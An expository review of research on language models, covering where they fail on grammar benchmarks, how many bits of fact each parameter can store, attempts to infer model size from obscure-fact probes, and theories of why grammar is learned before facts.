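*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) examines where models fail on grammar. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, averages 84.2 percent on BLiMP but scores between 49.6 and 63.8 percent on four of the hardest types. One of these types requires a model to prefer "It's herself who Karen criticized" to "It's herself who criticized Karen". The 70-billion-parameter model gets 49.6 percent of such pairs right, and the 8-billion-parameter version gets 55.0 percent.

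People find some of these pairs hard too. In the study by Warstadt and colleagues, individual judges scored 78 percent on the "herself" pairs but only 61 percent on another of the four types, which includes sentences such as "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed". A model that scores 50 percent on that type isn't far below a person. On the "herself" pairs, though, the 70-billion-parameter model is clearly worse than people.

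To test whether small models lacked parameters or just examples, Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design on 100 million tokens of web text. It scored below 50 percent on nine types. For each of these, they trained a new model after replacing 1 percent of the text with documents written by a large language model. Each document was an ordinary piece of writing, such as a news report or an advertisement, that included a sentence of the required kind. This added about 3,000 relevant sentences.

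The largest gain came on pairs about "only" and "ever". English allows "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes" but not "Those doctors who only Karla respects ever conceal many snakes", because "only" has to apply to the part of the sentence that contains "ever". The model's score on these pairs rose from 20.9 to 69.4 percent, above the 70-billion-parameter Llama's 63.8. Replacing 1 percent of the text with generated documents that did not target any type gave a score of 17.0, so generated text alone did not produce the gain. On the "herself" pairs, the score rose from 37.2 to 78.9, and roughly 30 example sentences were enough to raise it to 72.3.

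Eight of the nine types improved, as Renduchintala and Bhatia report, but four of those eight ended up between 41 and 52 percent, which is no better than guessing. The ninth type got slightly worse. Scores on the hard types also changed a lot when the added text targeted something else. For example, the score on the "only" pairs varied from 26 to 45 percent across the eight models whose extra documents targeted other types. The jump to 69.4 percent is well outside that range, but some of the smaller gains could partly be chance.

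A higher score doesn't prove that the model has learned the rule, either. All the added "herself" sentences followed one template, in which a noun phrase comes after "who". A model could pass most of the test by learning that a name is more likely than a verb in that position. The low starting scores suggest similar shortcuts. Random guessing would score about 50 on the "only" pairs, so the model that scored 20.9 usually preferred the wrong sentence.

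One such preference, for "that", shows up in two types of pair that test opposite sides of the same rule. The first type includes "Christina forgot that all plays that win worry Dana", where replacing the first "that" with "who" would be wrong. The second includes "Martin did find out what every cashier that shouldn't drink wore", where replacing "what" with "that" would be wrong. The small model scored 97.5 percent on the first type and 23.8 percent on the second. A model that always chose "that" would score 100 and 0, so the small model's near-perfect score on the first type is poor evidence that it knows the rule. Warstadt and colleagues had noticed the same asymmetry in earlier models and warned against drawing conclusions from one type alone. Targeted text raised the second score to 41.2 and lowered the first to 92.4, which looks like a weaker preference for "that" and perhaps some progress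 on the rule.

Results from Quebec French further complicate the flat line. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models on 1,761 minimal pairs from an official online guide to correct usage. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of size and settled between 85 and 90 percent at around 10 billion parameters. Averaged over the benchmark's 20 types of pair, Bloom with 560 million parameters scores 84 and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion scores only 90. Some of this gain may come from memory rather than grammar, since the guide is public and, as Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge, its sentences could be in the models' training text.

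Even the 72-billion-parameter model correctly judges only 60.3 percent of the pairs about prepositions left without an object, compared with 84.1 percent for the majority vote of native speakers. On pairs that depend on word meanings, the model scores 64.6 percent and the majority vote scores 81.4 percent. Beauchemin and colleagues attribute the model's low score on word meanings to a need for real-world knowledge, so those pairs may not test grammar alone. They suspect that the preposition rule is rare in training text.

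If they are right about the prepositions, that failure is like the ones in English. Models learn agreement well from web text because almost every sentence contains an example, but web text contains few sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized". Models of very different sizes therefore miss many of the same constructions, so their average score stays flat even though they haven't mastered grammar. For at least a few of these constructions, 124 million parameters were enough once the training text contained examples. This supports the claim that grammar needs few parameters, though Renduchintala and Bhatia did not try their method on larger models. It also suggests that rare grammar is more like trivia than the usual contrast between them implies, since a model's success with either depends on whether its training text covered the item.

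## How many bits of fact a parameter can hold

Researchers measure how much a model has stored by training it on invented facts. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) wrote a program that made up short biographies. One imaginary person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. The program chose these details at random, so a model that gives Anya's birthday correctly must have stored it.

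### Counting the bits

A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits. The program drew birth dates from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which makes 67,200 possible dates, and it drew the city of birth from a list of 200. Anya's date and city together therefore contain

$$\log_2 67{,}200+\log_2 200\approx 16.04+7.64=23.68\text{ bits}$$

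Her university (one of 300), subject (one of 100), employer (one of 263) and pronoun (one of two) bring the total to 47.6 bits. Each biography also names the city where the person works, but this adds no bits because it is always the city where the employer has its headquarters.

A model can also know part of a fact. If it gives the right birth city a probability of one half, it is one bit short of certainty, so it holds 6.64 of the 7.64 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these shortfalls over the names and details only, ignoring how well the model predicted phrases such as "was born on". For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the number of bits per parameter is then

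$$R=\frac{N\left(\log_2\frac{N_0}{N}+\log_2 S_0-\ell\right)}{P}$$

where $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details, and $\ell$ is the model's average shortfall per person in bits. The first term covers knowing which names are in the dataset. With a million people it comes to 7.3 bits each, so a full biography is worth 54.9 bits, and a 30-million-parameter model that had learned every one perfectly would hold 1.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that no model, whatever its design, can answer this accurately with appreciably less information in its parameters.

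### About two bits per parameter

They trained models of GPT-2's design with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, usually in different wording, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The ratio of depth to width made little difference. Models that needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter to hold the whole dataset learned nearly all of it. A model therefore needs about twice as many parameters to store twice as many facts of this kind.

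Allen-Zhu and Li checked that the models had not simply memorized sentences. They trained the models further on questions such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models could answer questions about most of the facts they had stored, although models filled to capacity were modestly less accurate.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from models that saw each fact 1,000 times. With 100 exposures it fell to about 1 bit, so a fact seen 100 times takes up about twice as many parameters. Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 8 after training had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits of fact per parameter. An 8-bit number can't hold more than 8 bits, so the models rounded to 8 bits stored about a quarter of the theoretical maximum.

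Irrelevant text reduced capacity more. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training text described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no irrelevant text. Putting a special marker in front of each useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. Raw web text has no such markers, so a model trained on it may store well under 2 bits per parameter.

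### Facts without MLP layers

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether models need MLP layers to store facts. They trained some models with MLP layers a quarter of the usual size and others with no MLP layers at all. After 1,000 exposures, both kinds still held about 2 bits per parameter. In a standard GPT-2 block, the MLP layer has about twice as many parameters as attention, so a model without MLP layers is much smaller and stores fewer facts in total. But attention parameters can evidently store facts. After only 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers reduced capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, while shrinking them still made no noticeable difference. MLP layers therefore seem to help a model learn facts quickly.

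This result counts against the idea that only MLP layers can hold facts. It's weaker evidence about where ordinary models store facts, because the models without MLP layers had to learn theirs some other way. A model with both attention and MLP layers might still put most of its facts in the MLP layers.

Another of their experiments suggests that this can happen. They replaced each MLP layer with 32 smaller ones, called experts, and the model used only one or two of them for each token. Capacity per parameter fell by a factor of 1.3, to around 1.5 bits, even though the model used less than a tenth of its parameters at a time. The experts made up about 94 percent of the parameters in each block. If attention had stored all the facts, each attention parameter would have had to hold about 25 bits, over ten times the capacity measured in the other models. Most of the facts must therefore have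 been in the experts, which are MLP layers.

Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that facts are confined to individual layers. When they removed the last block of a model near its storage capacity, the model lost far more than that block's share of the knowledge. They compare this to a safe with several combination locks. They did not include the numbers in the paper, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

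Mathematicians have approached the question from the other direction, by constructing an MLP layer that stores a given list of facts without any training. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues start from an old idea for a memory. Each question, such as the capital of France, is a list of numbers $k$ called a key, and its answer is another list $v$. The memory is the matrix

$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

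Multiplying $W$ by the key for France gives the answer for France plus a little of every other answer, each in proportion to how similar its key is to France's. If there are too many facts, or the keys are too similar, this cross-talk outweighs the right answer. The MLP layer that Garcia and colleagues constructed passes each key through two random matrices and multiplies the two results entry by entry, which makes different keys less similar. They proved that, when the keys and answers are evenly spread, the number of facts such a layer can hold grows in proportion to $n/\log n$, where $n$ is its number of parameters.

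No design can beat that growth rate. Picking one answer out of $F$ takes $\log_2 F$ bits, so $F$ facts take $F\log_2 F$ bits, and each parameter holds only a fixed number of bits. An earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters for the same number of facts. Inside a transformer, attention passes on a slightly inaccurate key, but Garcia and colleagues showed that their layer still works there if the right answer scores clearly higher than the others. Their construction proves that an MLP layer could store facts efficiently, but not that training produces the same arrangement. The growth rate also doesn't explain why the measured figure is 2 bits per parameter.

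### Random strings and random labels

A later measurement gave a higher figure. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models of GPT-2's design on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each string 704. To find how much a model had memorized, they calculated how many bits it would take to write out the dataset using the model's predictions, then subtracted this from the dataset's full information content.

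As the dataset grew, the amount a model stored rose, then levelled off once the model was full. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Across models, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused.

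Morris and colleagues found a figure 80 percent larger than the 2 bits of Allen-Zhu and Li, although they call it slightly larger. Their models only had to learn random strings, in which every token counts towards the total, while the models trained on biographies also had to learn English sentences and recognise the same fact in many wordings. The training differed even more. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps of 2,048 strings, so a model with 36,000 strings to learn saw each one about 57,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li used 1,000 exposures and doubt that more would have raised their figure, but neither experiment isolates the cause of the gap.

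The figure can also be much lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but had models memorize a random label for each example, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. There is evidently no single number for how much a parameter holds. The table converts the various figures into gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| What the model stored | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
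|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 1.75 GB |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 0.88 GB |
| Biographies, parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.61 GB |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 3.15 GB |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 0.69 GB |

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes on disk at 16 bits per parameter, so even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the file's size.

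### From invented facts to real ones

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They estimated that these texts total 20.5 billion words and believed that the texts contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. This upper limit of about 0.7 bits per word is a guess rather than a measurement.

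*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a much less optimistic estimate. Lu and colleagues measured how many facts models of different sizes could memorize and extrapolated the trend. They estimated that memorizing everything in Wikidata, the public database of facts linked to Wikipedia, would take a model with about a trillion parameters, not counting its token lists, and 100 passes through the data. They also found that models store redundant facts inefficiently, so information that the database repeats in another form may take up extra room. Wikidata is a different body of facts from Wikipedia's articles, and Lu and colleagues extrapolated from models they had trained, while Allen-Zhu and Li assumed a model filled to capacity. Still, Lu and colleagues' estimate is over 140 times as large, which suggests that a figure for bits per parameter is of little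 use for estimating how large a model must be until someone counts the bits in real knowledge.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to infer a model's size from how much it knows. If the number of parameters a model needs grows in proportion to the number of facts it stores, a model that knows many obscure facts must be large. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when a museum or university was founded, or what a little-known computer scientist works on.

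Six models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined the tiers. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7 billion doesn't. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer. In the revised version, Li removed 89 flawed questions and fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models:

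$$\text{score}=0.159\,\log_{10}(\text{number of parameters})+\text{constant}$$

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points, and the fitted line accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores. This is consistent with the finding that storage grows in direct proportion to size. There are many more obscure facts than famous ones, so a model may need ten times the storage to hold roughly the next tier of obscure facts.

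The line gives only a rough estimate of a model's size. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5, and the 90 percent range extended by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. The fit may also look better than it should, because Li used models of known size to choose the questions and dropped those that a larger model missed and a smaller one got right.

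Two readers, posting as Sturb and LawrenceC, found more serious problems in the April version. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, they pointed out that Li deducted marks for wrong answers, but the code then raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper. This helped small models most, because they guess a lot. It therefore flattened the line relating score to size, which made the size estimates for high-scoring models larger. They also flagged 9.4 percent of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, though they didn't trust that number either.

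Li accepted the criticism, explained that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days, and said the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer deducts marks for wrong answers. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of its estimate for the older Opus 4.5. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

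A more robust result from the same data is that, among open models of the same size released between 2023 and 2026, newer ones did no better on obscure facts than older ones. Sturb and LawrenceC tried several ways of breaking this result in the April version and couldn't. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Developers have evidently found ways to make models of the same size reason better, but not store more facts. This is good evidence that storing facts depends on the number of parameters more than some other abilities do.

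### The bits in human grammar

Nobody has counted the bits of grammar in a language model in the same way, and the nearest estimate is for people. In *Humans Store about 1.5 Megabytes of Information during Language Acquisition* (2019), Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language. Word meanings account for about 12 million of these and syntax for only about 700 bits.

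For word meanings, they treated each meaning as a point in a space with many dimensions and calculated how much learning the word narrows down where that point is. Their best guess comes to about 300 bits for each of 40,000 words. For syntax, they calculated how much information it takes to pick the right structure for a sentence out of all the possible ones. If every structure joins two parts at a time, a three-word sentence has two possible structures, so choosing one takes 1 bit. A five-word sentence has 14, which takes 3.8 bits. They added up these figures over a sample of sentences.

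These estimates are very rough. The estimate for word meanings ranges from about half a million to 40 million bits. The figure for syntax depends on which sentences are sampled, and it leaves out many idiosyncratic phrases. Word meanings are also part of knowing a language, so the 12 million bits do not measure facts about the world.

The 700-bit estimate for syntax also can't be converted into a number of parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, 700 bits would fit into 350 parameters, but the smallest TinyStories model had about a million and its grammar was still unreliable. A network needs parameters not only to record which rule English uses, but also to keep track of the subject and apply the rule. The estimate does make it plausible that the rules of grammar contain little information compared with a large collection of facts, which gives some indirect support to the claim that grammar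 takes up less of a model's capacity.

### Capacity as an upper limit

A model trained on real text can learn more than facts. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with passages from the web. Small models memorized a small collection of passages almost completely. Once the collection outgrew a model's capacity, the model memorized less about individual passages and got better at predicting new ones. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to save space by learning patterns that many passages share.

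Large models are far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of the text, so it must rely heavily on shared patterns. These include common facts as well as grammar. So many documents say that Paris is the capital of France that any good model of web text can predict it. Morris and colleagues' method would count this as a general pattern, so even a complete measurement of what a model had memorized would not separate facts from grammar.

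Li's argument treats a model's size as the sum of the parameters it uses for facts, for skills such as reasoning, and for language. This division is an assumption, because no experiment in the paper measures any of the three amounts. The sum also has no term for a parameter that helps with both facts and verb agreement. The rise in factual scores with model size doesn't show how the parameters are divided either. A model ten times larger would have room for ten times as many facts whether every model used a tenth of its parameters for facts or nine tenths.

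## Why grammar is learned before facts

Models learn most grammar early in training and most facts much later. This order seems to fit the idea that grammar takes up little of a model and facts fill the rest, but it could have a simpler cause. Grammatical agreement appears in almost every sentence, while most facts appear rarely. If models learn whatever is common first, the order may reflect the training text more than how models store grammar and facts.

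### How much text each ability takes

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of RoBERTa that differed mainly in the amount of training text. RoBERTa is a transformer that learns by filling in blanked-out words. There were three versions for each of four amounts of text (1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words), all drawn from Wikipedia and self-published books. The comparison also included the standard RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained copies with random parameters.

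Zhang and colleagues tested every model on grammar with BLiMP and on facts with LAMA, a gap-filling test. They also trained probes to predict ten kinds of label from the models' activations, such as a word's part of speech or the noun a pronoun refers to. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it a little further) on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests such as yes-or-no questions about a passage.

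To each set of scores they fitted a learning curve. With the constants renamed, it is

$$E(n)=P_\infty-(P_\infty-P_0)\,e^{-a n^{b}}$$

where $n$ is the number of words, $P_0$ is the score with no training, $P_\infty$ is the level the score approaches, and $a$ and $b$ control how early and how abruptly it rises. A model has made 90 percent of the possible gain once the exponential term has shrunk to 0.1. The abilities levelled off at very different points:

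| Ability | Fastest improvement | Where it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax, read by probes | About 1 million words or slightly less | 90 percent of the gain by about 10 million |
| Meaning, read by probes | About 1 million | Still rising slightly after 100 million |
| Agreement (BLiMP) | 1 to 10 million | About 10 million |
| Question words (BLiMP) | 1 to 100 million | 90 percent of the gain by 100 million |
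| All of BLiMP | 1 to 100 million | About 100 million, with 6 more points by 30 billion |
| Facts (LAMA) | After 100 million | Slowing after 1 billion, but many subtests still rising at 30 billion |
| Pronouns that need common sense (Winograd) | 1 to 30 billion | Not by 30 billion |
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | Mostly above 1 billion | Not by 30 billion, with one possible exception |

Models learn grammar before facts, but some grammar rules take more text to learn than others. The rules for question words took about ten times as much text as agreement. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those rules come up less often and link words that are further apart. The models never did well on one category, even after training on 30 billion words. That category includes the contrast between "Nobody ate more than two cookies" and the odd "Nobody ate at least two cookies".

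As with TriviaQA, part of the gap between grammar and facts may come from the tests. LAMA counts an answer as correct only if the model ranks it above every other token in its vocabulary. A model that moves "Florence" from 500th place to second for Dante's birthplace has learned something, but its LAMA score stays the same. The fact curve would probably rise earlier if the model only had to choose between two cities.

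It also matters whether a model needs more text or just more training. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Raffel and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed for T5 models and repeated the text in smaller collections. A model trained on about 500 million tokens of distinct text did about as well on language-understanding tasks as one trained on 34 billion. Zhang and colleagues stopped training each of their own models once it no longer improved on unseen text, so the models with little text also trained less. Neither experiment shows how many parameters grammar needs, because neither was designed to vary model size.

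### The order within a single training run

Researchers can also test copies of a model saved at different points in training, as Liu and colleagues did with RoBERTa in *Probing Across Time* (2021). According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the model acquired linguistic abilities fastest, learned facts and common sense more slowly, and never stably acquired reasoning.

A more recent study complicates the order. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, tested 19 saved copies of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Its BLiMP score levelled off early, while its score on EWoK, the test of basic world knowledge, rose gradually. But its score also levelled off early on COMPS, which tests a kind of world knowledge, the properties of different kinds of things. The model may still have had a lot to learn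 about those properties, but it had apparently stopped learning about them while its EWoK score was still rising.

Different models also tend to learn tasks in a similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared when models learned each of about 100 tasks, counting a task as learned once a model's score passed 0.5. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. For the Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, it was 0.91. So the order seems to depend more on the tasks and the training text than on the number of parameters.

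### How far to trust a probe

To train a probe, an experimenter might run "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" through a model and record the activations at "dogs" and "are". The probe predicts from these activations whether one word is the subject of the other. The experimenter trains it on many labelled sentences while keeping the model's parameters fixed.

A probe can learn the task itself, so a good score needn't mean that the language model had learned it. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task, which gives each word an arbitrary label, so that "dogs" might always be in class 17. No language model could have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. A probe is convincing only if it does much better on the real labels than on the arbitrary ones.

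Zhang and colleagues used their random models as a similar check. A network with random parameters still produces distinctive activations for "dogs", so a probe can learn from its own training examples that "dogs" is a noun. If the probe scores higher on a trained language model than on a random one, the improvement must come from what the language model learned.

They also measured how easily a probe could extract the labels, by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This takes fewer bits when the probe gives more probability to the right labels, so a probe that needs many examples before it predicts well needs more bits in total. This measure levelled off at about the same point as ordinary probe scores, so there was little sign that syntax becomes much easier to extract long after it first appears.

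A model may contain grammatical information without using it. Elazar and colleagues tested this with amnesic probing. They found the directions in a model's activations from which a simple probe could read a property such as part of speech, deleted those directions, and checked whether the model got worse at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property poorly predicted how much the model relied on it. Zhang and colleagues mention a related finding that RoBERTa can extract many grammatical features after training on little text, but needs billions of words before it prefers those features when generalising from ambiguous examples.

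The case for grammar being learned first doesn't depend on probes. BLiMP scores are computed from the model's own probabilities, without a separate classifier, and they also change little after 100 million words of training data.

Probes are less helpful for finding where a model stores its grammar. Zhang and colleagues' probes take a weighted mixture of activations from all the layers, so their scores can't identify a particular layer. Studies that probed BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, layer by layer have generally found syntax easiest to detect in the middle layers. But a middle layer's activations also depend on every earlier layer, so these results don't show which parameters are responsible.

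### Why a compressor would store grammar first

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, offer a mathematical account of the order. It starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are nearly the same problem. If a model gives the next token a probability of $p$, a good code can record that token in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so better predictions make for a shorter record. To reconstruct the text, one needs both the model and the record:

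$$\text{total length}=K(M)+L_M(X)$$

where $K(M)$ is the number of bits that describe the model and $L_M(X)$ is the number of bits that record the text $X$ with the model's help. Storing something in the model is worthwhile if it shortens the record by more than it lengthens the model.

Suppose an agreement rule takes 1,000 bits to store and shortens the record by half a bit per sentence. Over a million sentences it saves 500,000 bits, or 500 bits for each bit of storage. Suppose a fact takes 50 bits to store and saves 10 bits each time it comes up. A fact that comes up 1,000 times saves 200 bits for each bit of storage, while one that comes up three times saves only 30 bits, fewer than the 50 it takes to store. A model with limited space should therefore store the rule first, then the common fact, and leave out the rare one.

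By this argument, a model usually learns grammar before facts only because grammatical rules apply to so many sentences. A fact that came up 5,000 times would save 1,000 bits for each bit of storage, so the model should learn it before the agreement rule.

### A model of text with a long tail of facts

To turn this into predictions, Pan and colleagues describe an imaginary source of text, the Syntax-Knowledge model. For each sentence, the source selects a fact, and a syntax component then generates the sentence using a pattern determined by the kind of fact. The syntax component has a fixed size, however much text it produces. The supply of facts is unlimited, and some facts come up far more often than others.

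The facts come from a Pitman-Yor process, which statisticians usually explain with a restaurant. Customers arrive one at a time, and each either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. Crowded tables attract more customers. Here each customer is a sentence and each table is a fact (or a cluster of closely related facts), so a fact that has come up often is likely to come up again. If $N_k$ of the first $n-1$ sentences were about fact $k$, and $K$ different facts have come up so far, then for sentence $n$

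$$P(\text{fact }k)=\frac{N_k-\alpha}{n-1+\beta},\qquad P(\text{new fact})=\frac{\beta+\alpha K}{n-1+\beta}$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how readily new facts keep appearing, and $\beta$ matters mostly at the start. Suppose $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=1$, and ten sentences have covered four facts, which came up 5, 3, 1 and 1 times. The next sentence repeats the most common fact with probability $4.5/11$, or 41 percent, and each of the two rarest with probability $0.5/11$, or about 5 percent. It introduces a new fact with probability $3/11$, or 27 percent.

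For large $N$, the number of different facts in $N$ sentences grows roughly as $N^\alpha$, and the $i$-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to $i^{-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, a hundred times as much text contains about ten times as many facts, and the tenth most common fact is a hundred times rarer than the most common one.

#### How the error falls with more text

Even a perfect predictor can't foresee everything in a text, so Pan and colleagues calculate the excess, the extra bits an ideal learner uses because it doesn't yet know how the source works. The total excess equals the information the learner has to pick up about the source.

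Syntax has a fixed number of quantities to learn. If there are $n_s$ patterns with $d_{\mathrm{syn}}$ quantities each, the learner has to pick up an amount of information roughly proportional to $n_s d_{\mathrm{syn}}$, and the cost per sentence shrinks as $1/N$. Facts keep arriving, so after $N$ sentences there are about $N^\alpha$ of them to learn, with $d_{\mathrm{knw}}$ quantities each. Dividing by $N$ gives a cost per sentence of about $d_{\mathrm{knw}}/N^{1-\alpha}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess is therefore at most

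$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{knw}}}{N^{1-\alpha}}+\frac{n_s d_{\mathrm{syn}}}{N}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, using 100 times as much text divides the syntax term by 100 but the fact term by only 10. Most of the early improvement can therefore come from syntax, while most of the later improvement has to come from facts. This looks like the pattern in RoBERTa, although the formula is an upper limit for an ideal learner and doesn't describe how a transformer trains.

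#### How the error falls with more capacity

For model size, Pan and colleagues imagine a model that has access to every fact but can store only $C$ bits. It gives $m_i$ bits to fact $i$, which has frequency $p_i$. In the simplest version, each further bit reduces the error on that fact by a constant factor $b$, so the task is to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,b^{-m_i}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_i m_i\le C$$

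The solution follows in a few steps:

- An extra bit for fact $i$ removes an amount of error proportional to $p_i b^{-m_i}$. If this amount were larger for one stored fact than for another, moving a bit between them would help. In the best division it is therefore the same for every stored fact. Call it $t$.
- Solving for $m_i$ gives $m_i=\log_b(p_i/t)$. Common facts get more bits, and facts with a frequency below $t$ get none.
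- Adding up these amounts, with frequencies proportional to $i^{-1/\alpha}$, shows that the number of stored facts grows in proportion to $C$.
- Each stored fact then leaves an error of order $C^{-1/\alpha}$. There are about $C$ of them, and all the facts left out add an error of the same order, so the total falls as $C^{1-1/\alpha}$.

With $\alpha=0.5$, doubling the capacity doubles the number of stored facts and halves the error. This proportional growth in facts agrees with the experiments that found a roughly constant number of bits per parameter.

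Pan and colleagues tested these predictions on invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, except that some people appeared far more often than others. Small models learned only the people who appeared most often, and larger models also learned progressively rarer people. Even with ample training, a model failed to learn people who appeared below a certain frequency, which depended on the model's size. Early in training, the error fell for common and rare people alike, which Pan and colleagues interpret as the models learning the shared sentence patterns. It then fell for common people first and rare people later. When everyone appeared equally often, increasing the model's size barely changed the error until a critical size, after which the error dropped sharply.

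These experiments support the theory's account of facts, but its account of grammar rests more on its assumptions. The syntax component has a fixed size by definition, so unlike English, it has no long tail of idioms and rare constructions. Pan and colleagues then leave syntax out of the size calculation because their earlier result shows that a learner picks it up quickly. But that result concerns how much text a learner needs to pick up syntax, not how much capacity syntax takes. Their size law can't show that a larger model's extra parameters go to facts, because the calculation gives them nothing else to store.

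### Rare rules in models of five sizes

If frequency is what matters, a rare rule should be as hard for small models to learn as a rare fact. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues tested this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) by inserting made-up tasks into ordinary training text. They trained models of the OLMo design with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens.

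One task used 100 tokens picked at random and put in a hidden order. Each example consisted of two of these tokens and a label that depended on that order. The training text included only half of the 10,000 examples, and to do well on the other half, a model had to work out the order. The other task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In both tasks a rule connects the examples, so they are not collections of separate facts, but they are not English grammar either.

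Huang and colleagues varied how often the task examples appeared, from about 1,000 in each training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models could learn the tasks from much rarer examples than smaller models could. Only the larger models trained on the more frequent examples learned the rule for modular addition. So larger models gain the ability to learn rare rules as well as room for more facts.

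#### Why small models miss rare tasks

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues analysed a much simpler network that had to learn 32 tasks with a limited number of features, which are the patterns it can represent. They proved that the best network of a given size keeps the features with the highest utility,

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often task $k$ appears and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much feature $j$ helps with that task.

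Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the training examples and a rare one makes up 5 percent, and each task's successive features are worth 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task, and a network with room for five uses the fifth for the rare task. The smaller network could have learned the rare task if trained on it alone, but improving on the common task reduces the total error more.

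This explains which solution is best, but not whether training reaches it. In a small network, each rare example moves the parameters in a useful direction, but updates from common tasks undo the change before the next rare example arrives. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so they produce only weak updates, and what it learns from rare examples can build up.

Experiments with the OLMo models support this explanation. Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but delivered them in clumps, with gaps of up to 100 batches. The models learned less well when the gaps were longer, as one would expect if they forgot between clumps. Larger models retained more between clumps, as measured by test performance.

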